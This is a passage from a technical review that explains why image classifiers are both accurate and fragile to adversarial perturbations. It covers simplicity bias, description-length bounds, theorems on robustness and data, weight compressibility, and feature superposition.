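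Such a combination must also predict the labels of new images. If someone chose the signs of 3,072 uncorrelated, equally scaled directions to fit 10,000 images with random labels, the sum of the signed directions would have a correlation of about 0.44 with those labels by chance alone, and the correlation would disappear on new images.

Agreement between learners that differ in architecture and training task is further evidence that the features belong to the data. The strongest test would remove a specified pattern from the images and leave everything else unchanged. If the pattern is a source of both accuracy and fragility, networks of many designs trained on the altered images should be less accurate and more robust than those trained on the originals. Robustified images don't provide this test because fragile patterns remain in them.

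Even a pattern that passes these tests may not describe the objects in the photographs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers must separate real features that only an "alien" form of perception can detect from artefacts of deep learning. He compares these artefacts to lens flare, which forms inside the camera but reliably indicates a bright light, and to the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear when a limited number of waves approximate a sharp edge. The ripples are absent from the original signal, but they can show where the edge is. Scientists usually treat such artefacts as obstacles to theory, but they can be useful for prediction. A non-robust feature could likewise arise from the way a network processes images and still carry real information about them, in which case it would belong partly to the data and partly to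 the model.

Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which asks which regularities we may project to new cases. Goodman invented "grue" to describe things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds examined later. Goodman answered that people have a long record of projecting "green" and none of projecting "grue". Non-robust features have no such record in human language, yet they predict the labels of new test images. Buckner thinks philosophers should re-examine the classic answers to the riddle because of results like these.

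An ordinary test set cannot show which features to rely on beyond the training distribution, because it comes from that same distribution. A trace from one type of camera and a pattern in cat fur could predict the test labels equally well. Only images taken with other cameras would show the difference, though a theory of how each pattern arises could predict which one will fail on them.

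## Why learning simple regularities brings both accuracy and fragility

When several patterns predict the test labels equally well, the learner helps determine which ones a network uses. Training tends to settle on simple predictive rules even when more complex ones are available, a tendency known as simplicity bias. This bias helps explain why networks generalize, and in several settings it also makes them fragile.

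### Why learning needs regularity

Suppose someone labels images "A" or "B" by tossing a coin. A network can memorise 50,000 of these labels, but it will get only about half of the new ones right, because past tosses don't help predict later ones. A "no free lunch" theorem from 1996 shows more generally that, averaged over every possible way of giving inputs one of two labels, every learner correctly labels exactly 50% of the inputs it has not seen. In response, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that natural data have patterns, unlike nearly all of these labellings.

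A pattern makes learning possible because a short rule can then fit many examples. The description length of a rule is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in a language fixed before anyone sees the data. Short rules are scarce, since at most 2^k of them can have a length of k bits or less, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out. A rule with an error rate of e fits n independent examples without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance that any rule of at most k bits has an error rate of e or more and still fits all n examples is therefore no greater than

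2^k (1 − e)^n.

With 50,000 examples and a rule of 1,000 bits, this chance is below one in 100,000 for e = 1.4%, so if such a rule fits all the examples, its error rate on new ones is almost certainly below 1.4%. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the same reasoning guarantees only an error rate below 13%. A rule of 50,000 bits has one bit for each example and could be a list of the labels, and the guarantee is then 50%, no better than guessing.

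Goldblum and colleagues use a version that allows mistakes on the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For 1,000 bits, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is 8.4 percentage points. A network has millions of weights, but k is the length of its shortest description, which can be far shorter than the file that stores the weights. The formula also suggests why researchers can compare many models on one test set without much harm. Picking one of 100 million models takes only 27 bits, so with 20,000 held-out examples the best model's score is at most about 2.4 percentage points too high, with 99% probability.

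### A shared bias towards low complexity

The bound is useful only if natural data follow short rules and networks find them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that both are true, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute this length in general, but any successful compression sets an upper limit on it.

A trained classifier can compress labels. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, storing that label takes −log₂ p additional bits, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right. Storing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images directly takes about 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues needed far fewer, even counting the compressed network and the code to run it. They also prove that such compression is impossible for random labels. On a large enough set of randomly labeled examples, no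 classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the examples it was fitted to.

One experiment on the networks' side of the argument converted tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays and ad clicks, into images with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, still generalized well on these images, and a description-length bound accounted for most of their accuracy. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple repeating sequences more often than complex ones.

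The experiments on language models measure complexity in very small languages, such as formulas built from addition, multiplication and integer division, so they do not show that a rule for recognising cats is short in the same sense. The compressed labels are stronger evidence that some short rule for photographs exists, but they do not identify it. Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on adversarial inputs separately from the theorems they discuss.

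### Short rules that people do not use

The description-length bound applies to the average error on the training distribution, where adversarial examples almost never occur. Two rules can agree on almost every natural image and disagree on images that differ from them by 8/255 per pixel value. Training on ordinary data does not penalise this difference.

A short rule can be robust, as "Bright images belong to class A" is. The counting argument also applies to robustness if we count a rule as wrong on an image whenever some change within the perturbation budget makes it wrong. A short rule that resists attack on all 50,000 training images will then probably resist attack on new ones. Ordinary training doesn't check for this resistance, so it can produce a rule that lacks it.

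Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which rule a network will learn by adding up two costs:

length of the rule + N × average bits needed to correct each label.

In an invented example, a rule based on the background of a picture takes 200 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per label to correct its errors. A rule based on the animal's shape takes 5,000 bits, plus 0.1 bits per label. The background rule gives the shorter total description until the training set reaches (5,000 − 200)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 12,000 examples. If both rules needed 0.1 bits of correction per label, the shape rule would never give the shorter description, however much data of the same kind was added.

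Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks trained to classify coloured handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue. Small watermarks at the edge of the image were a more complex cue, because a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Marty and colleagues calculated the training set size at which networks should switch from one cue to another, then trained networks on sets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all settings.

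With more data, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape in one set-up, and from shape to the watermarks in the other. A larger training set can therefore make a network rely more on the cue people use or less on it. Marty and colleagues estimated a cue's description length from how quickly a network learned that cue alone, so "simple" here partly means "easy for this network to learn", and the prediction is less independent than the correlation suggests.

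### Surface statistics and high frequencies

Photographs contain many cues, and nobody controls how complex each one is. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, separated fine image statistics from recognisable objects by changing the statistics while keeping the objects recognisable. One filter kept roughly the coarsest 37% of the wave patterns that make up each image, and another removed a random tenth of the patterns, the same ones from every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested each trained network on every version. The table gives the error rates.

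| Training images | Unaltered test images | Coarse patterns only | Random tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Coarse patterns only | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random tenth removed | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three kinds | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

A network trained only on coarse patterns had an error rate of 6.35% on unaltered images, close to the ordinary network's 5.22%. Coarse patterns are therefore almost enough for high accuracy. The ordinary network had access to the same coarse patterns, but the rule it learned misclassified almost a quarter of the images when the fine patterns were removed. Making the network more than twice as deep hardly helped. Training on all three kinds of image removed most of the problem, though Jo and Bengio doubt that it taught the network anything more abstract.

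Jo and Bengio conclude that networks learn surface regularities instead of high-level concepts, but their results support the weaker claim that networks depend on statistics that matter little to people. Filtering also adds faint ripples to an image, and the networks may have reacted to these as well as to the missing detail. Jo and Bengio use sample pictures to show that the objects remain recognisable, but they do not measure people's error rates.

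*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly from the high-frequency part alone, which contains fine patterns that people can barely make out. The network misclassified the low-frequency part of each image, which looks almost like the original. These examples were selected, and other results in the paper show that coarse, low-frequency patterns matter more. Networks trained on low frequencies alone reached 62% to 77% accuracy on ordinary test images, depending on the cut-off, while those trained on high frequencies alone reached 9% to 20%.

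The order in which a network learns patterns also fits a simplicity bias. A network trained on correct labels used coarse patterns from the first pass through the data and added finer ones later. When the labels were shuffled, so that no short rule fit them, the network did not favor coarse patterns and took 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that coarse patterns come first because they best predict labels chosen by people.

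The low scores for high frequencies may be misleading, because those networks were trained without the coarse patterns that dominate the test images. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) ran a fairer test by filtering the training and test images in the same way. They ordered the 3,072 directions of CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them, kept only some, and trained ordinary networks on the filtered images.

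| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Directions that hold only 2% of the variance are enough for 85% accuracy. The theory of Haldar and colleagues assumes that the slight variation of images in such directions predicts the label. Their own experiments did not settle this, but it is true for CIFAR-10, where even the last 1,024 directions predict the label far better than chance. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the part of an image in those directions has an L2 length of only about 0.2, so an attacker who can change an image by a distance of 0.14 can erase most of the difference between two images in those directions.

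High frequencies account for only some of the fragility. Wang and colleagues made a trained network less sensitive to fine detail by blurring the filters in its first layer. Under an attack that could change each input value by up to 0.03, this raised accuracy only from 0.3% to 8.6%, whereas an adversarially trained network reached 40.3%. The blurring also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.6% to 63.1%.

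### A simple and a complex cue together

To test simplicity bias more directly, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which they knew every cue (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020). They define a cue's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. In one dataset, each input has 50 values. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one straight piece separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so using one of them fully takes four pieces. Any one of the 50 values determines the label.

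Shah and colleagues then shuffled some of the values between test examples to see which ones a network used. Shuffling the first value reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 had no effect. The same happened with 249 complex cues. Networks easily learned the complex cues when the simple one was missing.

In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly using the digit alone, and replacing the photograph made no difference. One of these networks, when trained on the photographs alone, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

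Ignoring good cues makes a network more fragile than it has to be. A classifier that averaged all d cues could be fooled only by changing many of them, which takes an L2 change proportional to √d, but a classifier that uses one cue can be fooled by a change of fixed size, however large d is. When Shah and colleagues computed a single change that fooled a network on many of the digit-and-photograph images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit. Networks of different designs also had nearly the same weak point, because the same cue was simplest for all of them.

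The bias can even reduce ordinary accuracy. When the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right, the networks still used the simple cue and got about 95% of test examples right. Neither adversarial training nor averaging several networks made them use the complex cues.

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple cue, one three-band cue and many values of pure noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple cue are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band cue, and the network is almost perfectly accurate.

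They only conjecture that the same happens with natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such studies use partly artificial datasets because it is hard to say what the separate features of a photograph are. Networks in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are fragile because they add up hundreds of weak clues, while here they are fragile because they ignore dozens of strong ones. In both cases, training finds a linear or nearly linear rule.

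### A robust network that training does not find

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that training can produce accuracy and fragility together even when a robust network of the same kind exists. Their data form k round clusters in d dimensions, and all the points in a cluster have the same label. Each centre is at a distance of √d from the origin, and the points vary around it with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 per coordinate. The clusters must also be few and nearly perpendicular to each other:

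k (m + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10,

where m is the largest inner product between two centres, ignoring its sign.

The network has one hidden layer of any width, whose units add a constant to their weighted inputs and pass on only positive totals. The theorem requires the number of training examples to be at least k(ln d)² but not astronomically large, and it assumes idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After fitting all the examples, this training approaches a network that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum-margin solution, which is the one with the smallest weights that score every example at 1 or more. Frei and colleagues prove that every network meeting these conditions generalizes well and is fragile.

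In an example where d is 1,000,000, σ is 0.001 and the centres are exactly perpendicular, the condition allows up to 1,777 clusters. The example has 1,600, half in each class. The centres are about 1,414 apart, and each point is about 1 from its own centre.

A robust network for these data has one hidden unit per cluster. For a cluster with centre μ, the unit computes 4μ·x/d − 2. This is 2 at the centre and −2 at every other centre, so only one unit responds to any given point. An attacker has to move a point by about 500 to switch off its unit. For noisier clusters that still meet the condition, Frei and colleagues prove that an attacker has to move a point by more than √d/8, here 125, to flip the answer.

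Another network has one hidden unit per class, which responds to all 800 clusters of that class. Its score at every centre is +1 or −1, as required. But an attacker can move a point slightly away from all the centres of its own class and slightly towards all those of the other class. Together, these 1,600 small shifts flip the answer once the point has moved a distance of √(d/k), or 25. A typical coordinate, which is about 1 in size, changes by only 0.025. With 100 clusters in total, the point would have to move a distance of 100.

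Training favours shared units because they need smaller weights. Leaving out the constants, 800 separate units need squared weights totalling at least 1.6 to give each centre of one class a score of 1, while a single shared unit needs only 0.057. This is a simplification because a trained network may spread the computation over many units. For trained networks in general, the theorem guarantees that a change of at most a constant times √(d/c²k) flips the answer, where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. The theorem does not give the constant, so it establishes how fragility grows with the number of clusters but not the exact figure of 25.

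The damaging change points along the sum of one class's cluster centres minus the sum of the other's. This direction depends only on the data distribution, so the same change works on almost every input of a class and on every network that training can approach, whatever its width or starting weights. Under the theorem, universal perturbations and transfer between networks both follow from the way training combines the clusters.

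The fragility in this theorem comes from the learner. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same points would withstand changes of size proportional to √d when the clusters are as tight as in the example. The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because they do not form a few nearly perpendicular clusters.

### When no learner can find the robust rule

Prach and Lampert prove a result they call "No Free Robustness", in which changing the learner does not help. For any training set size n, they construct a family of two-class problems with three properties:

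- For every problem in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- One simple learner finds a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on every problem.
- Every learner has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the problems and training sets.

For 50,000 training examples, the construction needs only 23 input values. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they specify one of the 4,194,304 corners of a 22-dimensional cube. A coin toss determines the label of each corner, and each complete set of tosses defines one problem in the family. The last value also encodes the label, as +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny.

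The sign of the last value always gives the correct label, so a learner can classify accurately from that value alone. But an attacker can set it to zero, which leaves only the first 22 values to identify the label. A robust classifier would round each of these to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then look up the label of the resulting corner. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners. The other corners have random labels, so the learner can only guess them, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 50.6%.

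A robust rule exists here, but it is a table of more than four million arbitrary labels with no short description. As in the no free lunch theorem, learning some of the labels doesn't help predict the others. Whether the result applies to photographs depends on how regular their robust features are. People recognise animals by shape after seeing far fewer examples than there are possible shapes, which suggests that the robust rule for photographs is much more regular than the table.

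CIFAR-10 still resembles the construction in some respects. Prach and Lampert kept the 16 directions in which the images vary most and the 2,560 in which they vary least, and removed the 496 in between. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images, but a robust one reached only 35% robust accuracy. Like the corners of the cube, the strongest directions were easy to fit on the training images but generalized poorly. The weakest directions generalized well but, like the faint last value, were not robust to attack.

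Prach and Lampert also show that enough data would always solve the problem if a robust classifier exists and all input values lie between 0 and 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier then needs at most 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to δ/2 per value, where d is the number of input values and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255, that is about 10^3,700 examples. Data with a low intrinsic dimension should need far fewer, but the bound doesn't account for this.

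### How much more data robustness needs

Even when a rule is very simple, learning a robust version can take more data than learning one that is accurate only on unaltered inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes whose inputs follow bell curves around opposite centres, θ and −θ. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each value of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees one example from the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, but wrong on more than 99.9% if an attacker can change each value by up to 0.5.

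The learned weights are mostly noise, which has a typical size of 5, compared with 1 for the true weights. On ordinary inputs, the contributions of this noise largely cancel. An attacker who chooses each change to the input by the sign of the corresponding weight makes the contributions add up, as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight to a typical size of 1, and the classifier then gets nearly every attacked input right.

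Schmidt and colleagues prove that the gap between the data needed for robust accuracy and for ordinary accuracy grows with the dimension d. In their model, the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), and one example is enough for an error rate of 1% on unperturbed inputs. If an adversary can change each input value by up to ε, averaging requires about ε²√d examples, and no learner can succeed with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d. Below that number, a single perturbation per class makes every learner misclassify about half of the inputs, so a shortage of data is enough to make perturbations transfer between learners.

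The amount of extra data depends on the distribution. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 can learn from one example and withstand any change smaller than 1. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, whose digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

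These theorems have different implications for whether a better learner or more data would remove the fragility. The last row of the table shows the bound from Tsipras and colleagues.

| Data in the theorem | Could another learner be robust with the same examples? | Would more examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular clusters | Yes, nearest neighbour if the clusters are tight | No, within the theorem's limits |
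| Binary values, linear classifier | Yes, with rounding | Yes, for small budgets |
| Two bell curves | No, below the minimum number | Yes |
| Cube with random labels | No, on average over the labellings | Yes, but the number needed doubles with each dimension |
| One strong clue, many weak ones | No | No |

The first two results describe limits of particular learners, as does the theorem of Shah and colleagues. The next two concern the data together with the number of examples. Only the bound of Tsipras and colleagues implies that any highly accurate classifier must be fragile, and it relies on the assumption that the strong clue is sometimes wrong.

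Experiments on photographs suggest that the number of training examples matters a great deal for robustness. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it learned to resist attacks on nearly all of its training images, but this robustness generalized poorly. The network's accuracy on test images was about 87% when they were unaltered and only 47% when they were attacked.

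Some of the extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into ordinary error and instability, which is how often a small change alters the network's answer. Measuring instability takes no labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce it. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in two simple models, more data can at first widen the gap between robust and ordinary models' accuracy on unaltered inputs.

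Prach and Lampert measured how the amount of training data affects networks built so that a small change to the input cannot change the output much. This design makes it possible to guarantee a minimum robust accuracy. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised this minimum by about 5 percentage points, while longer training on the same images helped much less. One architecture reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one training loss and 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy with another, so the architecture did not prevent generalization.

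Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. In ordinary training, this assumption makes accurate rules for photographs much easier to learn. But it apparently does little to help networks find robust rules, since convolutional networks were no better at this than networks built without it.

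## Compression inside the network

A short rule for labelling photographs compresses the data. A trained network can be compact in two other ways. A few neurons or directions may account for most of a layer's weight, or a layer may store more features than it has dimensions. Either can make the network fragile, but neither follows directly from the compressibility of the data. For example, a penalty on the weights can make a network compressible even if the labels are random, and a network with evenly spread weights can apply a rule as simple as "bright images belong to class A".

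### When a few directions dominate a layer

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. The matrix's singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies layers in which a few singular values, or a few neurons, are much larger than the rest. Engineers want such layers because deleting the small parts saves memory and time.

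Two 100-by-100 diagonal matrices can have the same total size but differ in how much an attacker can stretch a change to their input. Suppose the even matrix has 1 in every diagonal position, and the uneven one has 9.95 in the first position and 0.1 in the other 99. Both have a total size of 10, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A change of length 0.1 in a random direction has a root-mean-square length of 0.1 after passing through either matrix, because this average depends only on the total size. If an attacker points the change along the first axis, the even matrix leaves its length at 0.1, but the uneven one stretches it to almost 1.

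The theorem of Barsbey and colleagues limits the largest stretch ‖W‖₂ of a matrix W with h rows and columns:

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F.

Here ‖W‖_F is the total size and k is the number of dominant singular values. The other singular values make up a share ε of the sum of all singular values, and the k-th largest is smaller than the largest by a fraction β. For a fixed total size, the limit therefore rises when fewer singular values make up most of the sum, or when the dominant ones differ more in size. A similar theorem covers L∞ changes, using the sum of each neuron's absolute weights instead of the singular values.

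An upper bound does not prove that a network is fragile. With k = 1, the formula gives 1 for the even matrix, which is exact, but about 50 for the uneven one, whose largest stretch is 9.95. No matrix can stretch anything by more than its Frobenius norm, so the limit of 50 is weaker than the obvious limit of 10. Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower bound,

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F,

which does guarantee a large stretch, but only if the dominant values hold nearly the whole sum. It guarantees nothing for the uneven matrix. If the 99 small entries were 0.01 and the first entry were just under 10, it would guarantee a stretch of at least 4.3.

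Even a large stretch is harmless if it also moves the classes apart. If two classes differ only along the first axis, the uneven matrix widens the gap between them by the same factor as it amplifies the attack. Stretching helps the attacker when the layer strongly stretches a direction in which the classes are close together and later layers respond to the result.

For a whole network with two classes, the theory says the average loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus δ·L·‖c‖, where δ is the perturbation budget, L is an upper limit on the combined stretch of all layers but the last, and c contains the last layer's weights. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on small networks that distinguished the digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying how many directions each layer could use. The bound was about ten times the measured rise in loss, but the two correlated at 0.947, so the bound is better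 for ranking these networks than for predicting how much an attack will raise the loss.

### More compressible weights, same images

To separate the effect of uneven weights from the effect of large weights, Barsbey and colleagues reset the total weight size of some networks after every training step. In one such network, trained on MNIST, a penalty on the sum of the singular values made the hidden layer more compressible, and accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also lined up more closely with the dominant singular directions, as the theory predicts. Fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 also became more fragile when the researchers concentrated the weights in either a few neurons or a few singular values.

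They also fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and the related Swin Transformer, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. The table shows their accuracy on unaltered images and under attacks with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Penalty strength | ViT, CIFAR-10, unaltered | ViT, attacked | Swin, house numbers, unaltered | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
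| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are the clearer of the two, because ordinary accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while robust accuracy fell by 30. The images were the same in every row, so the data cannot account for the difference.

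Concentrated weights also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. When Barsbey and colleagues made all the weights larger instead, ordinary attacks became more effective but universal ones did not. This fits the idea that a dominant direction is a weak point for every input. The weakness persisted after adversarial training and carried over to new tasks. When the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted only a new last layer for CIFAR-10, the networks with more concentrated weights were still more fragile.

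Compressibility does not always harm robustness. Some earlier studies found that sparse networks are more robust. Barsbey and colleagues saw small gains when the penalty was weak, partly because a standard penalty of this kind also shrinks the weights overall. Setting individual weights to zero, rather than whole neurons, offset some of the damage from L∞ attacks. This is consistent with the theory, because a neuron with fewer nonzero weights gives an attacker fewer small contributions to add up.

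### Storing more features than dimensions

The second kind of compression is in how a layer stores features. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains wheels", and the layer records its strength along one direction. A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but it can store more than 100 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

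Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. Suppose a one-dimensional layer has to store two features, each present in 1% of inputs. It can record the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A unit that passes on only positive values then recovers the first, and a unit with the opposite sign recovers the second. If the features are independent, both are present in only one input in 10,000, so the scheme rarely fails. Without such units, the scheme works badly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that any purely linear method of reading the two features leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained.

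The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading the layer along vⱼ gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is the unwanted contribution from the other features. If it is usually small, a network can suppress it by subtracting a threshold and ignoring anything below zero.

Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions stores a target feature and 1,000 others, each of which overlaps with the target by +0.1 or −0.1, a typical overlap for random directions in 100 dimensions. An ordinary input contains four of the others at strength 1. Their interference is at most 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 removes all of it. Now suppose the strength of each of the 1,000 other features changes by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, the target's reading typically moves by √1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.03. If an attacker matches each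 sign to the sign of the overlap, the reading rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, and the network detects a feature that is not there.

The change has an L2 size of 0.32. If the attacker applied all of it to the target feature, the reading would rise by only 0.32 and stay below the threshold. Superposition makes the attack about three times as effective, which is roughly the square root of the number of features per dimension. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, but the many small contributions now come from overlaps inside the network.

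### Changing superposition in small models

Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in 2022. Shi and colleagues report that the adversarial vulnerability of Elhage's small models more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extend the experiment and argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

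Gorton and Lewis's models compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct all 100. Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in such a model, so they varied how often each feature was present, from every input down to one in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, measured as features per dimension. They attacked each model with a change 10% as large as a typical input and measured the reconstruction error. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used.

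Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs on which the models are tested. Gorton and Lewis expect this to weaken the trend rather than create it, and they checked by holding the data fixed and training the models adversarially. Adversarial training lowered both the number of features per dimension and the vulnerability. In one pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much average interference as the robust one.

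The amount of superposition explains only part of the vulnerability. Many robust models withstood attacks better than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Vulnerability also dipped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine, but Gorton and Lewis do not settle on an explanation.

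### Indirect evidence from a real network

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a long list. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 that had learned to resist attacks of different sizes on ImageNet images. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to separate.

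They could think of no other explanation, but there are at least two. The activity of a robust network may vary in fewer directions, which would make that activity easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap. Alternatively, adversarial training may discard features because they are fragile in the data themselves, as in the artificial test in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. Superposition would then fall as a side effect of robustness without having caused the fragility.

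Gorton and Lewis also counted the directions their autoencoders used. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images altered by a strong iterative attack, but only to 128 for a weaker, single-step attack. The larger increase is consistent with the idea that attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But the autoencoders were trained on ordinary images, and may use more directions for any unfamiliar activity.

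Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They calculated each direction's share pᵢ of the autoencoder's total activity, then defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F, the effective number of features, equals 50 if 50 directions share the activity equally, and less if a few dominate. Adversarial training raised F to as much as double when networks had to tell only two classes apart, and lowered it by up to 60% when they had ten. If superposition causes fragility, F should have fallen in both cases. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training halved F in some early layers and quadrupled it in some late ones.

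Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features. This is evidence against the claim that robustness always requires less superposition, but not against interference as a mechanism for adversarial fragility. F measures how evenly a network uses its features, not how their directions overlap, so a network could store more features and still avoid the most harmful overlaps. The feature count also depends on the autoencoder's settings.

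### The missing test

The decisive experiment would change only superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this. The closest attempt is *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), which narrowed the layer before the final one so that the directions for different classes had to overlap.

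The first experiments used an artificial task in which the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in the input. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, the class directions became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When the layer had only two dimensions in total, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 75.8% with two, 31.0% with three and 11.1% with four. The attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, so superposition is enough to create fragility in this setting.

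The results for photographs were different. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 2 to 10 dimensions before the final layer. An attack that changes the prediction from truck to car also shifts the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. The overlaps between class directions predict these shifts. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual shifts, along with the networks' accuracy. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 2/255, and the corruptions were common ones such as blur and noise.

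| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation with predicted side effects | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

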